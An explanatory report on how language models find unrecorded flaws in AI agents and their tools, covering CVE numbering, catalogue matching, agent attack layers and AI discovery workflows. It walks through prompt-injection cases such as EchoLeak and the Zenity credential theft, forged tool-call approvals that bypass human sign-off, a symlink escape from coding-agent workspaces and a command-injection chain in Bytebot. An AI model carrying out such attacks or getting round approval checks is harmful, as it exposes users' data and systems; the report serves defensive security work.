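# How AI finds zero-day vulnerabilities in AI agents and their tools, and why CVE matching and signatures miss them

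## What are zero-days, CVE records, signatures and AI agents?

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the maintainers don't know about, or have had no time to fix, when somebody finds or uses it. The name refers to the number of days they have had to prepare. Security researchers have long looked for these flaws by hand, and language models can now find them too, including in the software that AI agents use. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it chooses, such as reading a file, querying a database or running code. Many of the products that companies use to find weak points in their own systems work from lists of recorded flaws. A flaw that a model found last night is not on those lists, so defences that depend on them can miss it.

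### How an AI agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise last month's sales report. The framework sends the model the request and a list of functions it may use. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In this case, the call specifies a file-reading function and the name of the report file. The framework calls the function, adds the report's text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then either makes another tool call or writes the summary, which ends the loop.

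The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that offers tools through it is an MCP server, and the application that houses the model, the host, connects to that server as a client. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, divide a session into three stages:

1. Discovery: the host fetches the list of tools, each with a plain-language description and a specification of the arguments it takes.
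2. Selection: the model weighs the user's request against the descriptions and picks a tool.
3. Invocation: the model writes the arguments, the host forwards them, and the server runs the code behind the tool and returns the result.

MCP specifies little beyond the format of these messages. As Sun and colleagues point out, it does not enforce that a tool does what its description says, and it does not limit the server's privileges. Servers often have direct access to the files, processes and network of the machine they run on. In the sales-report example, a model writes the file name, perhaps after reading a web page or an email in which a stranger has hidden instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). The file name then becomes input to an ordinary program, which can have the same kinds of flaws as other software.

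### Zero-days and n-days

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is the international effort that assigns numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading what they should not, changing what they should not, or stopping the product from working. An insecure default setting usually counts. Flooding a server with traffic until it fails usually does not, and neither does a computer virus, because it is a malicious program rather than a flaw in another product. The rules do not allow the type of technology alone to decide whether a flaw gets a number, so a flaw in an AI product is as eligible as a flaw in a printer.

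A zero-day becomes an n-day once it is public, where n is the number of days since then. Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google and Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* (2026) describes one of each, both among six flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added in one week of February 2026 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using. The zero-day was in Chromium, the engine of Google's Chrome browser, which kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. Google knew of an exploit, meaning a working attack, when it announced the fix. The n-day was in a video component of Microsoft Windows, and its CVE number dates from 2008.

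When a flaw becomes public, the vulnerable code stays the same but more people know about it, so an owner who does not install the update is at greater risk than before. Many owners are slow to update. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a post in which two CISA officials cited figures from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Those figures show that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. An attacker can therefore succeed for years without using zero-days.

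### How a flaw gets its number

Suppose a researcher examines the MCP server from the sales-report example. The server should read files from only one folder, but it has a path traversal flaw. It does not check the file names it receives, so a specially written name can reach files elsewhere on the machine.

She reports it privately to the maintainer. The CVE Program does not prescribe how to disclose flaws, but its rules describe the common practice. The finder keeps the flaw secret under an embargo while the maintainer writes a fix, and the two agree on a publication date.

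CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers on request. They include software companies, open-source projects, national incident-response teams and firms that run bug bounties. The authority whose remit best fits the flaw, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. A small open-source project may well not be an authority, and if no other authority covers it, the request can go to MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE Program and serves as an authority of last resort. MITRE requires the requester to identify what the flaw affects, categorise it and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and not a duplicate.

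An authority that assigns CVE numbers can reserve one while a flaw's details are still secret, but it may not number a flaw that nobody intends to publish, and MITRE doesn't publish a record until the flaw is public. This means the catalogue leaves out secret flaws by design, but it can include unfixed ones, because the CVE Program tells authorities to assign a number whether or not a fix exists. So a zero-day is not always an unrecorded flaw. When a flaw becomes public because attackers are already using it, it can get a CVE number within days or hours, even though its maintainers had no time to prepare.

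On the agreed date, the maintainer releases the repaired version with a security advisory, a notice describing the flaw and the version users should install. Some flaws get an advisory but never a CVE number. The numbering authority should publish the CVE record within 24 hours of making the number public, and must do so within 72. The record must include at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, as far as the authority knows it, and should list the fixed versions. If a flaw is already public and the authority with the first right to number it declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw is real and, if so, has another authority number it.

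An authority can later reject a record that turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability, and a maker who denies that the flaw exists can have the record marked as disputed.

The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a new record typically appears there within an hour. Analysts then work through whatever public material they can find and add several things:

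- a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of flaw, in which path traversal is number 22;
- a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), if the record does not already have one;
- a statement of which products and versions the flaw affects, in a standard naming scheme that software can read, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).

A second analyst checks the result. NIST used to aim to do this for every record, but in April it announced that it would give priority to flaws under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in critical software (NIST, 2026). The little file-reading server might therefore wait a long time. NIST made the change because there were too many new records to keep up with. *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives 48,171 new CVE records for 2025.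 NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the count for 2026 above 100,000 by the middle of November.

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 and combine how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage would follow. The score measures danger only in part, because a flaw can score 9.8 and never be attacked.

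For that reason, CISA keeps a separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. The catalogue therefore excludes flaws without a CVE number, even if attackers are using them.

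Federal agencies have to act on the KEV catalogue. A June 2026 directive replaced the 2021 order that created it. Agencies now set their deadlines by four criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*: whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the worst combination, and must also check whether somebody broke in before the update. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, about 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

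A flaw in Cisco's Identity Services Engine, an identity-management product, received all of these labels at almost the same time. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* reports that Cisco published an advisory for CVE-2026-76460 on 16 September 2026, with a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue the same day, citing evidence that attackers were using it, so they had probably found it before it appeared on any public list. CISA gave agencies until 19 September to fix exposed systems.

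### Matching, signatures and code-scanning rules

Finally, a scanner on a company's network checks for the path traversal flaw by catalogue matching. It lists the installed software, compares names and versions with the product statements in the NVD or a similar database, and raises an alert giving the server, version and CVE number if they match. This takes few resources and covers thousands of machines, but the scanner never reads the program's code. If the researcher had never written to the maintainer, the same scanner would have listed the file-reading server as installed and reported nothing wrong with it.

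People often speak of signatures as if they were the same thing. A signature is a stored pattern that identifies a known attack, a malicious file or a vulnerable system, and the pattern lives in different places depending on the product:

- On the network, an intrusion-detection system compares passing traffic with strings or sequences that earlier attacks contained.
- In files, antivirus software looks for the fingerprint of a malicious program, or for a run of bytes characteristic of it.
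- On an endpoint, meaning a single laptop or server, security software watches for a telling series of events, such as a document viewer that starts a command shell.

Some scanners also hold signatures of vulnerable systems. They send a harmless request and compare the reply with the one a vulnerable version is known to give. A signature doesn't need a CVE number, but somebody must have seen the attack, file or vulnerable system before. A file signature can still detect known malware that an intruder installs after getting in through a new flaw.

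Code-scanning rules work on the source code and look for a class of flaw. The usual method is to trace a taint path, the route by which input that an attacker controls (the source) reaches a dangerous operation (the sink). The first step of VIPER-MCP, the system that Sun and colleagues built to audit MCP servers, is a clear example. It has one query for each of three classes:

| Class of flaw | Source | Sink | Defence that clears the path |
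|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (part of an input runs as an operating-system command) | Arguments of a tool | Functions that run shell commands | Escaping of special characters |
| Server-side request forgery, SSRF (the server sends requests to addresses the attacker chooses) | Arguments of a tool | Functions that send web requests | Validation of the address |
| Path traversal | Arguments of a tool | Functions that open files | Reduction of the path to its plain form |

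The query traces each value from function to function and raises an alert only if some path leads from source to sink without passing such a defence. It doesn't use product names or version numbers. On the file-reading server, it could find the unchecked file name before anyone had reported it. The alert would still be only a suspicion, because the query can find paths that no real input can take.

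### "Nothing to scan for"

This report tests the claim that a flaw can't be matched against a catalogue that has no record of it. The popular version of this claim comes from a sponsored article that Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, ran in 2026. The article discusses models such as Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is good at finding flaws and writing exploits for them. It warns that such a model can find a zero-day in a company's applications, its AI agents, the tools those agents call or the underlying packages. In that case, it says, "There is nothing to scan for, because the flaw has never been catalogued." The article recommends monitoring what software and agents do while they run, and presents this as the only reliable approach.

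A vendor paid for that article and stands to gain if readers accept the remedy. Other vendors have the same incentive. Contrast Security, for example, sells runtime protection and advertises that its product blocks attacks with "no patch required and no CVE needed". Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a post for the consultancy TrustedSec, called Mythos "legitimately impressive" but also complained of vendors who talk as though the old rules no longer applied.

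Despite the commercial interest behind it, the claim is true of catalogue matching almost by definition, because a tool that compares versions with records cannot produce an alert when the record is missing. But the sponsored article wrongly extends the claim to every tool that inspects code without running it, on the ground that a scanner "cannot flag a zero-day that does not yet exist". The flaw exists before its record does. The file-reading server failed to check file names from the day its maintainer wrote it, long before the flaw had a CVE number, and a code-scanning rule for path traversal needs only the code.

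## Which parts of an AI agent can be attacked, and what does an attacker gain?

The last section covered one flaw in one program, a file-reading server. A working agent consists of several programs, and an attacker can start with any of them. The table lists them roughly from the outside in.

| Layer | What it does | Typical flaw | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message channels and web interface | Carry requests to the agent and its answers back | Missing or weak login | The agent's own powers, or the machine it runs on |
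| Agent framework | Passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls | No check on where a tool call or an approval came from | Use of the agent's tools without the model or the user |
| Tool handlers and MCP servers | Carry out the tool calls | Command injection, SSRF, path traversal | Commands, files or access to the internal network |
| Launcher | Starts the agent and its servers, often after fetching packages | Running commands from a settings file without asking | Code running with the user's rights |
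| Dependencies | Supply the packages that the other layers use | Inherited flaws and malicious packages | Whatever the program that loads the package can do |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent's code and file access | Gaps in what it confines | Files and tools outside the sandbox |
| Stored credentials | Give the agent access to other systems | Too many rights | Those other systems |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also uses seven layers but divides them differently, with separate layers for the model, its memory and cooperation between agents. Chu argues that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Many real attacks cross several layers, which gives defenders more than one chance to stop them.

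### Message channels and the web interface

People send an agent requests through a chat window, a messaging app or a web page. Anyone who gets past the login can give it orders as its owner would.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's own computer, where it can browse the web, manage files and run code. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) describes ClawJacked, a flaw found by researchers at Oasis Security. A malicious website could break into a visitor's OpenClaw instance by repeated guessing, then use the agent to extract data. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in February 2026. Guessing a way in is an attack on access control and doesn't require the model to read anything, although Ristig and Hill classify ClawJacked as prompt injection.

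A flaw in this layer can also give an attacker more than access to the agent's tools. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework for building agents that comes with its own web server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026), affected versions lacked a login check, and an outsider could run their own code on the machine hosting the kit. Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026) describes another flaw, published in September, with the maximum severity score of 10. If the server had pytest, a common testing package, installed, an outsider could run code by submitting a specially prepared replay of a test session. Neither attack depended on how the model responded.

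### The framework

Normally the model writes a tool call and the framework runs it. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of the company Stealth, presented a pattern of flaws they named CoreBreak, in which agent products from AWS, Google and Vercel ran tool calls that no model had written. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the software accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking where it came from. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so safety instructions to the model and filters on its output had no effect.

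The attacker needed something different for each product:

- **AWS.** A logged-in user of Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, could put a tool call into the last message of a request, and the service would run it.
- **Google.** Developers using ADK can require a person to approve a sensitive tool call. An attacker who could insert events into the session's history could forge the approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* lists three missing checks: whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed approval at all, and whether the approved arguments matched the original call.
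- **Vercel.** Two packages connect coding agents in a sandbox to tools on the host machine. They accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the location of an approved helper program. Malicious code already running in the sandbox could meet that condition and then look up secrets or deploy software.

All three companies released fixes. Vercel's software now requires a one-time authorisation for each request, tied to a tool call that the model actually made. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an attacker could use only the tools configured for that agent, so an agent with no tools gave the attacker nothing to run. The public advisories do not address whether anyone exploited these flaws in a live system before the fixes.

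AWS fixed its hosted service but left similar behaviour in Strands, the open-source framework that the researchers say the service is built on. On 5 August The Hacker News confirmed that Strands still ran a tool call found in the latest message without first calling the model. AWS had responded with a documentation page, where it tells developers to build the message history themselves and not from input that a caller can influence. A Strands application is therefore at risk only if its developer lets untrusted people write into that history. AWS has published no separate CVE record for Strands.

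Even when the model writes the tool call, an attacker may have chosen every word of it. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the framework ran the repeated text as a real call. They reproduced this with six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Google's ADK. A tool therefore has to check its arguments even when the call is correctly formatted.

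### Tool handlers and MCP servers

Bytebot is an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. It has 16 tools and runs inside a container, a walled-off environment with its own files and processes. Sun and colleagues used VIPER-MCP to find a command injection flaw in Bytebot's file-writing tool. The handler, which is the code behind the tool, takes the file's path and contents as arguments and does not check them.

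An attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker writes a request to save a file, and places it in text that the agent will process. The destination looks like a file path, but it includes extra characters that a command shell would read as the start of a new command.
2. The model chooses the file-writing tool and copies the destination into the path argument. The tool's specification asks for a string of text, and this is one, so the framework forwards it.
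3. The handler inserts the path, unchecked, into the text of a shell command. It runs that command with the rights of root, the account that can do anything on the system.
4. The shell reads the attacker's extra characters as a separate command and runs that as root too.

The attacker can use the injected command to open a connection back to their own machine and control everything in the container. The attack might still fail at step 2, because several of the 16 tools do similar things and the model may choose another one, or because the model may rewrite an argument that looks malicious. The handler is still vulnerable in either case, and an attacker can try again with different wording.

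An attacker with root rights inside a container gets any files, passwords and network connections available there. The container's isolation limits the damage, because reaching the host machine would require a second flaw or a container whose owner had given it access to the host's files.

A flaw in bytebot let an attacker run commands through a tool meant for writing files. Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its owner installed it to run commands. Giving such a tool to an agent that reads strangers' email may still be a bad decision, but the remedy is to remove or restrict the tool.

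### Why an ordinary flaw matters more behind an agent

Command injection, SSRF and path traversal are much older than AI agents, but agents change who can exploit them. To attack a conventional server, an outsider usually needs a network connection to it, which a firewall can block. The attacker Sun and colleagues consider never connects to the MCP server and only influences text that the agent reads. The agent then chooses the tool, fills in the arguments and sends the call from inside the network. An attacker can therefore use a web page or an email to reach a server that its owner never exposed to the internet.

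Many owners expose their MCP servers. The abstract of a TROOPERS conference talk, *Breaking the Control Plane*, reports that developers frequently treat these servers as private tools while leaving them open to the whole network. The speakers found critical flaws in an Atlassian MCP server with more than four million downloads that let them run their own code on it. CloudSEK, a security vendor, cites a scan by another firm, Knostic, that found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login.

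It is easy to confuse the code flaw with the prompt injection that delivers input to it. The bytebot flaw is in the file-writing handler and exists whether or not anybody attacks, while prompt injection works on the model. An attacker can have one without the other:

- With prompt injection alone, the attacker can misuse the tools for what they were built to do, such as sending a confidential file by email.
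- With the code flaw alone, the attacker needs another way to supply the input, such as an account on the system or a direct connection to the server.
- With both, a stranger can make a tool do something that it was never meant to do.

The fixes differ too. A model that is better at ignoring hidden instructions is less likely to pass an injected command to the handler, but the handler remains flawed. Correcting the handler stops the injected command whatever the model writes, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing other tools. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, says servers must treat all tool-call arguments as untrusted. Many servers don't do this. Ananto and colleagues tested 273 MCP servers and confirmed security bugs in tools on 118 of them.

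Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, made the same distinction after attacking coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism". In one attack, he proposed a code change with a bug report in its description. The agent took commands from the report, had them approved because they looked safe, and posted the output, which contained secrets, in the public discussion. Each step was acceptable by itself. Meged reported several variants to Anthropic, which paid him and fixed each one, but he then found another way through.

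The best-known case of delivery from 2025 is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The research group Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model, and the employee did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions then led the model to put confidential data into an image's web address, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it automatically loaded the image. Copilot filtered outside links, but some ways of writing a link got past the filters. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

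EchoLeak gave the attacker information but no control of a machine. It shows that a read-only agent may still leak what it reads if another part of the system sends data out.

### Instructions passed between agents

An agent can also hand work to another agent. In the IETF draft, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls one resulting attack "protocol pivoting". In this attack, an agent reads a hidden instruction, calls an MCP tool against an internal service, and then delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent trusts this task as much as any other from the first agent, and deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

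The June draft describes this as a pattern but gives no real case of all four steps. In October 2026 Mohiuddin reported that several organisations had fixed flaws he had found. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) names five: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In each case the flaw was SSRF in an MCP server that did not check where an address or path from the agent would actually lead.

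Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not restrict redirects or check the network addresses it contacted, so a crafted argument could send its requests to internal systems. The advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. JPMorgan's server had two document-fetching tools. Mohiuddin says one accepted only addresses on an approved list, while the other fetched any address. He also says five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

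The French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* goes further, saying that at every organisation an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others. The technical details of the Google flaw describe a server that sends requests where it should not. That flaw does not require a second agent, and it is serious if an attacker can steer even one.

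Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security firm X41 D-Sec, considers this a form of prompt injection rather than a new kind of attack, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. That describes the delivery well, since a second agent is one more place for a malicious instruction to arrive. But the fixes at Google and JPMorgan were to server code, and filtering prompts alone would have left those servers vulnerable. So far the October cases are good evidence that unrelated teams make the same SSRF mistake, but weaker evidence that attacks spread from agent to agent in practice.

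### Launchers and dependencies

A settings file often contains the command that starts an MCP server on the same computer as the agent, and that command may download a package first. Anyone who can change the file can choose what runs.

Up to version 0.23.0, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, loaded settings from the current project's folder without asking the user, according to GCVE's *GHSA-xrxf-jgv3-qmrm* (2026). An attacker could put commands in a shared project's settings, and they would run as soon as a developer started Codex there, so the attacker didn't need to influence the model.

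A tool that sets up agents can also turn stored text into code. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes such a flaw, separate from CoreBreak, in the AgentCore command-line tool. When a developer imported an existing agent, the tool copied a description of its collaborators into a comment in a new Python file. A crafted description could end the comment early, and Python would treat the rest as code. The attacker needed an account in the same AWS environment and permission to edit the description, and somebody then had to run the file. AWS fixed the tool, but updating it did not repair files it had already generated, so developers had to remove the affected agents, import them again and redeploy them.

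The packages that the agent and its tools depend on sit beneath the launcher. A flaw in a package affects every program that uses the vulnerable part, and the people who use those programs may not have chosen the package. CloudSEK mentions a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that users had downloaded nearly half a million times. The flaw let attackers run code remotely and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

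Some packages are malicious from the start, or become so after an update. CloudSEK describes postmark-mcp, a package with a hidden backdoor, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use, in September 2025. Ristig and Hill report that attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious add-ons, called skills, to OpenClaw's public collection. Many posed as productivity or cryptocurrency tools and could install software that steals information. These packages do what their creators intended, so they contain no accidental flaw for a researcher to report. Installing one can have the same result as a successful attack on a vulnerable package.

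### Sandboxes and stored credentials

A sandbox, such as the container around bytebot, restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Many coding agents also confine their changes to a single folder, called the workspace.

Researchers at the security company Wiz got around that second kind of restriction in six coding assistants. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that they used symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. A malicious project could include a link that looked like its own settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the workspace. When the agent edited the apparent settings file, it changed the outside file. The researchers used this to add their own key to the list the computer accepts for logging in, which would give an attacker lasting access.

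Several of the assistants asked for the user's approval but did not clearly show which file would change. Windsurf changed the file before the user could answer. Amazon, Cursor and Google accepted the reports and fixed their products. Anthropic disagreed that its product, Claude Code, had a vulnerability, because the user had chosen to trust the folder and approved the edit. Current versions of Claude Code follow the link to its real destination. ITPro found no evidence of attacks using the technique.

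Even if a sandbox works perfectly, an attacker who gets inside can reach whatever its owner put there. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands in a sandbox and reach AWS credentials. Credentials are the passwords, keys and temporary tokens an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. An attacker who steals them can often use those systems as the agent would, without finding another flaw.

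SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used one prompt to reach other agents. The prompt led an AgentCore agent to send a request to the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get its own temporary credentials. AgentCore used an older version of that service, which returned the credentials in response to a simple request. Their default role had far more rights than one agent needed, so the researchers could list other agents in the same account and region, download their source code and read users' stored conversations.

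Zenity reported this in December 2025. By February 2026 AWS had moved AgentCore to the newer metadata service, which requires a token before it releases credentials, but the default role kept its excessive rights until at least September. If the role had covered only the agent's own data, the stolen credentials would not have given an attacker access to the other agents in the account.

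## How does a language model find a flaw that nobody has recorded?

Someone looking for an unrecorded flaw can run the program on strange inputs until something breaks, search its code for dangerous patterns, or read the code to check whether it does what it should. Software has long handled the first two, but the third required a human expert until language models became good enough at it.

### What fuzzers, rules and models can detect

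Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs. A fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a check for whether a run revealed a flaw, and the usual oracle is a crash. Testers often add sanitizers, which stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, so that errors that would otherwise go unnoticed also count as crashes. This approach suits C and C++ programs, where a small memory error can give an attacker control. Every alert also includes the input that caused it.

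Code-scanning rules don't run the program, and they detect only paths between listed sources and sinks.

A language model reads function names, comments, documentation and neighbouring code, which give evidence of what the programmer intended. It can compare that intention with what the code does.

In an invented example, a team keeps its documents behind an MCP server with one tool for reading files and another for deleting them. Each file has a number and an owner, and the server takes the user's identity from the login.

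```
read_file(file_id, user):
    record = look up file_id in the database
    if record.owner is not user: refuse
    return the contents of the file at record.location

delete_file(file_id, user):
    record = look up file_id in the database
    erase the file at record.location
    return "deleted"
```

The read handler lets only a file's owner read it, but the delete handler doesn't check ownership, so any logged-in user, or an agent working for that user, can delete anyone's files.

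A fuzzer would call the delete tool with thousands of numbers. Some calls would return an error because no such file exists, and the rest would return "deleted". Because nothing would crash, the fuzzer could erase all the team's documents and log every run as successful.

A path traversal rule would not raise an alert either, because the user supplies only a number and the file's location comes from the database, so an attacker cannot reach outside the folder. The data also takes the same route in both handlers, so a rule that flagged it in the delete handler would also flag the safe read handler.

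The read handler checks who owns a file, which shows that the programmer cared about ownership when writing it. Deleting a file usually requires at least as much permission as reading it. Like a person reading both handlers, a model can therefore suspect that the programmer forgot the check in the delete handler.

Older tools can enforce a rule such as "only the owner may delete a file" once somebody has stated it. A tester could write an oracle that looks up the owner after each deletion, or a code-scanning rule that requires every file handler to call the ownership check. A language model can work out the rule from the code without being told it, but it may guess wrong. The team may want anybody to be able to delete old files, or the software that calls the handler may have already checked ownership.

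*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini) lists 15 real flaws of this type in Fider, an open-source app for collecting user feedback. Fider's maintainers fixed them after XBOW and Aikido, two companies with AI security systems, reported them. In one, a key issued for one customer's site also worked on another's, which let an attacker take over the other site. In another, the app did not limit guesses at a sign-in code.

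Fuzzers also miss flaws that their oracle would recognise, because they never produce the right input. TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice* describes how Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite that traditional fuzzing had missed. A model can also read the code first to narrow the search and then write the fuzzer itself. PentesterLab (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber did this with the compression library zlib. The model judged that another reading of such heavily reviewed code was unlikely to reveal much, so it wrote small programs, called test harnesses, to feed inputs to about a dozen entry points. It also dismissed one crash because a real program was unlikely to create the conditions for it.

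### The discovery loop

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare first asked an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that gave the company early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, explains why this did not work well. In a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try before it filled the model's context window, the text the model can work with at once. The agent then had to compress its notes and could lose earlier findings. Cloudflare now splits the job into many small tasks.

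Workflows of this kind differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps. On the invented document server, they would go like this:

1. **Map the code.** An agent records how to build the program, where outside input enters and which parts trust which others. Here it would note that every file has an owner and that the user's identity comes from the login.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** An agent looks for one type of flaw in one part of the code, and suggests that the delete tool lacks an ownership check. Cloudflare typically runs about fifty such agents at once.
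3. **Trace it.** An agent follows the route from the outside to the suspected flaw, looking for a check somewhere along the way. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage, since a flaw in a shared library is harmless in a program where no attacker's input can reach it.
4. **Test it in isolation.** On a scratch copy of the server, the agent creates two accounts and has one try to delete the other's file. If the attempt fails, the model reads the error, changes its hypothesis and tries again.
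5. **Try to refute it.** A separate agent with different instructions re-reads the code and looks for reasons why the finding is wrong. Cloudflare does not let this agent add findings of its own, and found that it removed much more noise than telling the original agent to be careful.
6. **Report it.** The workflow merges duplicates and writes up the cause, the steps to reproduce the flaw and its severity.

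The order varies. Cloudflare confirms a flaw before tracing it. It also sends code that its agents covered thinly back for another pass, because models tend to drift towards the types of attack that have already worked.

### IronCurtain

IronCurtain is an open-source research prototype for running agents in structured workflows. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (April 2026), its creator, Niels Provos, described a workflow that uses it to look for vulnerabilities.

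An agent called the orchestrator directs the investigation but never reads the source code. It reads a shared journal, then picks the next agent and writes its instructions. Agents can add entries to the journal but can't change old ones. Each agent starts with an empty context window and loads what it needs from the journal and other saved files, so a long investigation does not overflow the window.

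The project page for IronCurtain sets out the agents' jobs:

- An analyst lists functions and the calls between them, and gives no verdicts.
- A designer specifies a test harness, and a reviewer rejects the design if it is vague.
- A builder writes the harness with sanitizers switched on, and a validator checks that the function under suspicion really ran.
- A discovery agent feeds the harness inputs chosen to test one hypothesis.
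- A triage agent reproduces each finding independently, checks that an outsider could trigger it, and searches public trackers for duplicates.

The harness can be as small as a single function extracted from the program, which allows millions of trials a second. If the suspected flaw involves several functions, the designer can link real source files together or use a full build. The workflow pauses for a person if the harness design gets stuck, and again before it accepts the final report. A run may end with "no exploitable vulnerability found".

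Provos first tried the workflow on a flaw in OpenBSD's networking code that Anthropic had publicised as a find by Mythos Preview. He had committed the faulty code in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercially available model, identified the flaw by reading the code but could not prove it because the container could not start an OpenBSD machine. Provos then used a stronger model, Opus 4.6, outside the workflow and steered it by hand. Opus wrote a fuzzer for a single function, found that the trigger was a window of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion, and crashed a live virtual machine.

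This was a weak test of discovery because Provos already knew the code contained a flaw. His later runs are better evidence. After he improved the instructions and the journal, the workflow found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. With GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), it found an 18-year-old flaw in how a library allocates memory. Provos used a stronger model and his own guidance to judge how serious that flaw was. He withheld the names of the affected projects until their maintainers could publish fixes, so outsiders could not yet check the claims.

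### Tests of ability

Early results mostly concerned known flaws. In 2024, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang reported that agents could exploit n-day vulnerabilities. Finding an unrecorded flaw is a different task because there is no published description to start from.

In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 language models, including some sold on criminal forums. It found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, it tested eight models. All of them completed both vulnerability research tasks, and four wrote a working exploit for a simple program.

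The models improved, but by less than the percentages suggest. Forescout picked the eight models from the previous year's best performers and from models with strong scores elsewhere, and left out criminal models. It also ran them as agents with a command line, whereas the 2025 models had only advised a researcher. Each research task was a short piece of code with one flaw, and a model had up to five tries. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 also solved a harder exploit task. Four models produced no working exploit, and one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex, had refused to try.

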